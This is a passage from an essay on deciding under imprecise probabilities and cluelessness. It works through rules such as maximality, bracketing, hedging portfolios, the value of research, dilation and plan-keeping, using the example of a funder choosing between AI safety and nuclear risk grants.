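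Under DiGiovanni's rule, a person finds the largest collections of views that rank two options when combined, and follows them if they agree. Suppose someone deciding whether to kick a puppy gives 90% of their weight to the clueless view, 5% to a version of consequentialism that sets aside effects on everyone but the puppy, and 5% to following their conscience. Combining the clueless view with either of the others leaves the options unranked, so the person leaves it out and doesn't kick the puppy. In the same way, a funder who had promised money to a nuclear organisation could choose to pay it because of the duty to keep promises, even if they gave that duty only a small weight.

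The verdict can depend on how someone divides their views. In a case that DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer called Elena finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can leak it to the press or report it internally. She gives 60% of her weight to a slightly partial form of consequentialism and 40% to virtue ethics. The two views recommend different actions, so she may do either. But if she describes the same moral outlook as four views, by splitting consequentialism into impartial and partial forms and virtue ethics into a form that stresses honesty and one that stresses loyalty, only one of the two actions is permissible.

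DiGiovanni leaves this problem to future work. Ameenah, a competition entrant, proposed accepting a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate way of dividing the views. Under this stricter test, kicking puppies would still be wrong, but more of the difficult choices would stay unranked. Nobody has a full account of which divisions are legitimate, but a funder can still use the test informally. They can rely more safely on the promise to the nuclear organisation if it settles the choice however they describe their values, rather than under only one description.

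### Dividing the money

A donor might be able to avoid the problem by supporting several causes, as St. Jules (2020) shows in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*. A programme that helps poor people might harm farmed animals by leading those people to eat more meat, and it might help or harm wild animals. A programme for farmed animals also has uncertain effects on wild ones. In his made-up example, a donor who also funds a wild-animal programme, and divides the money among the three in the ratio 1:4:5, benefits humans, farmed animals and wild animals under every view considered.

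A commenter found a limit to the argument, which applies when the effects on all three groups can be added up on one scale and the programmes' worst cases are independent, so that they could all happen together. In that case, a portfolio that can't do net harm must include at least one programme that can't either, and the donor could fund that one alone. St. Jules replied that hedging can still help when the programmes' effects are linked. For example, one programme might be worth anything from −1 to 2, and another always worth 1 minus the first. Either could do harm on its own, but together they are worth exactly 1.

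AI and nuclear work could be linked in this way. Suppose each grant does slight harm in the scenario that doesn't suit it.

| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Nuclear work | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Half to each | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| Keeping the money | 0 | 0 |

Under both probability functions, splitting the money evenly between AI and nuclear work is better than keeping it. Neither grant alone is better than keeping the money under both. Maximality therefore rules out keeping the money, but it still permits giving everything to AI work, which is best under *p*₁, or everything to nuclear work, which is best under *p*₂. St. Jules would go further and choose only among portfolios that beat doing nothing under every view. He describes this as a personal preference, since consequentialists usually see nothing special about doing nothing.

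With constant returns, a split between the two causes can beat a third option in expectation under every probability function, as the 25/75 split beat resilience work. But under each function, funding one of the two causes alone does at least as well as the split. Splitting still appeals to a cautious funder because it makes the worst case less bad, though it also makes the best case less good.

Diminishing returns can change this. In the original example, suppose half the budget achieves 90% of what the whole budget would achieve in either cause. An even split is then worth 0.558 under *p*₁ and 0.108 under *p*₂. It beats giving everything to nuclear work under both functions, but it is still worse than giving everything to AI work under *p*₁. For the split to beat both alternatives under both functions, half the budget would have to achieve more than about 97% of what the whole budget would.

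### Paying for research first

Research looks attractive when the funder's problem is a lack of knowledge. Suppose a study could establish for certain whether AI progress will be fast. The funder would then make the AI grant if progress will be fast, when that grant is worth 0.60, and the nuclear grant if progress will be slow, when that grant is worth 0.10. Doing the study first would be better than making the AI grant immediately by 0.08 × (1 − *w*), and better than making the nuclear grant immediately by 0.58 × *w*.

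If the set includes *w* = 1, the study gains nothing over AI work under that function, so maximality doesn't require the funder to give up anything for it. If *w* lies between 0.05 and 0.9, the study gains at least 0.008 over AI work and at least 0.029 over nuclear work. Maximality then requires the study if doing it loses less than 0.008 in value. Delay can easily lose more than that. If waiting a year made the AI grant a tenth less effective under *p*₁, AI work now would be better than the study whenever *w* was above 0.57.

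Most studies are less conclusive, but a funder can still rank the grants if the results move the whole credal set past one of the thresholds worked out earlier.

| Question | Finding | Better grant |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI progress be? | *w* is above 0.121 under every function | AI |
| Does today's safety research apply to AI built much later? | The AI grant removes more than 5 millionths of the risk under *p*₂ | AI |
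| How likely is nuclear war to end civilisation? | The nuclear risk under *p*₂ is below 0.2% | AI |
| How dangerous is a rapid transition to advanced AI? | The AI risk under *p*₁ is below 0.67% | Nuclear |

The nuclear question may be the easiest to study, because much of the disagreement is about nuclear winter. But reassuring findings about soot would not settle the indirect risks of a war. A funder also can't assume that more varied evidence will narrow a credal set faster, because *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* (2025) finds that it sometimes reduces uncertainty less than repeating the same kind of study.

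I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with precise probabilities never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that his theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules now available, so a person with such beliefs can prefer not to look.

One cause is dilation, as in the choice between the two envelopes. Suppose a risky project is worth 0.20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and its probability of success is exactly one half. Its expected value is 0.10, so the funder should prefer it to a safe project worth 0.09. A consultant offers a free memo predicting success or failure, but the funder knows so little about the consultant that the prediction's chance of being right could be anything from 10% to 90%. Whichever outcome the consultant predicts, the project's probability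 of success now ranges from 10% to 90%, and its expected value from 0.02 to 0.18. The two projects are then unranked, so the funder might choose the safe one, even though it was worse under every probability function before they read the memo.

Some rules, including maximin, can require a person to avoid such evidence. Bradley and Steele prefer rules that only permit this. A funder who is sure to fund the risky project whatever the memo predicts loses nothing by reading it.

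Research can also have side effects as uncertain as those of the grants. Kollin and colleagues cite two of Friederich's examples: research on new pathogens may help people who want to make bioweapons, and publicity about catastrophic risks may give malicious people ideas. A study of what drives AI progress might be most useful to companies trying to speed it up. Saving money or training staff to build capacity leaves the outcome to whoever controls the money and staff later. In the example with *w* between 0.05 and 0.9, the study's guaranteed advantage was only 0.008 millionths, or one in 125 million, and nobody can show that its side effects are smaller than that. This objection is weaker against modelling soot than against a public study of AI, but it means that more research isn't automatically the safe choice.

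### Heuristics, duties and personal reasons

Thorstad and Mogensen argued in 2020 that clueless people can rationally rely on heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore many long-run effects. They have also examined robust satisficing, which favours the option that does well enough across the widest range of scenarios. The result depends on the standard for "well enough". If the standard is 0.09, a split of about 12% for AI work and 88% for nuclear work meets it at every value of *w*. If the standard is 0.10, no split meets it at every value, and giving everything to AI work meets it over the widest range, from *w* = 0.138 upwards. This small change in an arbitrary standard moves nearly all the money from nuclear work to AI work, so the funder should have a reason for the standard before seeing which split it favours.

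Duties are less sensitive to such choices. A foundation that has promised a second year of funding should normally provide it, and one that has invited applications from both fields should judge them fairly by the same criteria. Neither duty depends on which cause does more good. Fairness might even support a lottery between two equally strong applicants. The argument is weaker for a lottery between the causes, because only people can be treated unfairly and most people are at risk from both catastrophes.

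Personal fit matters most to someone choosing a career. A person who would be twice as effective in nuclear policy as in AI safety still can't rank the two on impartial grounds, because maximality would require a thirtyfold improvement. Since neither option ranks above the other, they can reasonably choose the work they would enjoy and stick with.

If no other reason applies, the funder can pick arbitrarily. This is no worse by impartial standards than agonising over the decision, and it takes less time. The main danger is that a pick that feels arbitrary may reflect a bias, such as favouring the field the funder's friends work in, but the funder can prevent this by tossing a coin.

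### Keeping to a plan

The funder's freedom to pick either cause becomes a problem if they choose afresh each time. Suppose they commit money to AI work in January, move it to nuclear work in June, and move it back in December. Suppose also that each move wastes a tenth of the money on cancelled contracts and new arrangements.

| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| January: AI work | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| June: nuclear work | 0.018 | 0.090 |
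| December: AI work | 0.486 | 0.016 |

Maximality permits each move because the new grant is better than the old one under one of the functions. By December, though, the funder has an AI grant that is 19% less effective than the one they started with. The result is the same as in a money pump, except that nobody set out to exploit the funder.

A plan prevents this because the funder can compare whole sequences of choices in January. Under both functions, switching twice is worse than staying with AI work, and switching once is worse than funding nuclear work from the start. That leaves AI work throughout, nuclear work throughout, or a fixed split, and the funder picks one and keeps to it.

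Kollin and colleagues use a similar method, taken from Rabinowicz, to stop bracketing from leading people through cycles of choices. They first exclude any plan that would at some stage require choosing an option with a lower expected value under every function, then apply bracketing to the rest. Keeping to such a plan never requires the funder to act against a ranking. In June, for example, the funder may either stay with AI work or leave it.

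A plan also has to allow for learning, and Kollin and colleagues admit that their version may not handle new information well. To address this, the funder can write down in advance what would justify a switch. If it is already funding AI work, for example, it might decide to switch if nuclear work becomes better under every function in the set, even after counting the cost of moving. A discouraging headline about AI safety, or a new programme officer with different tastes, would not meet that condition.
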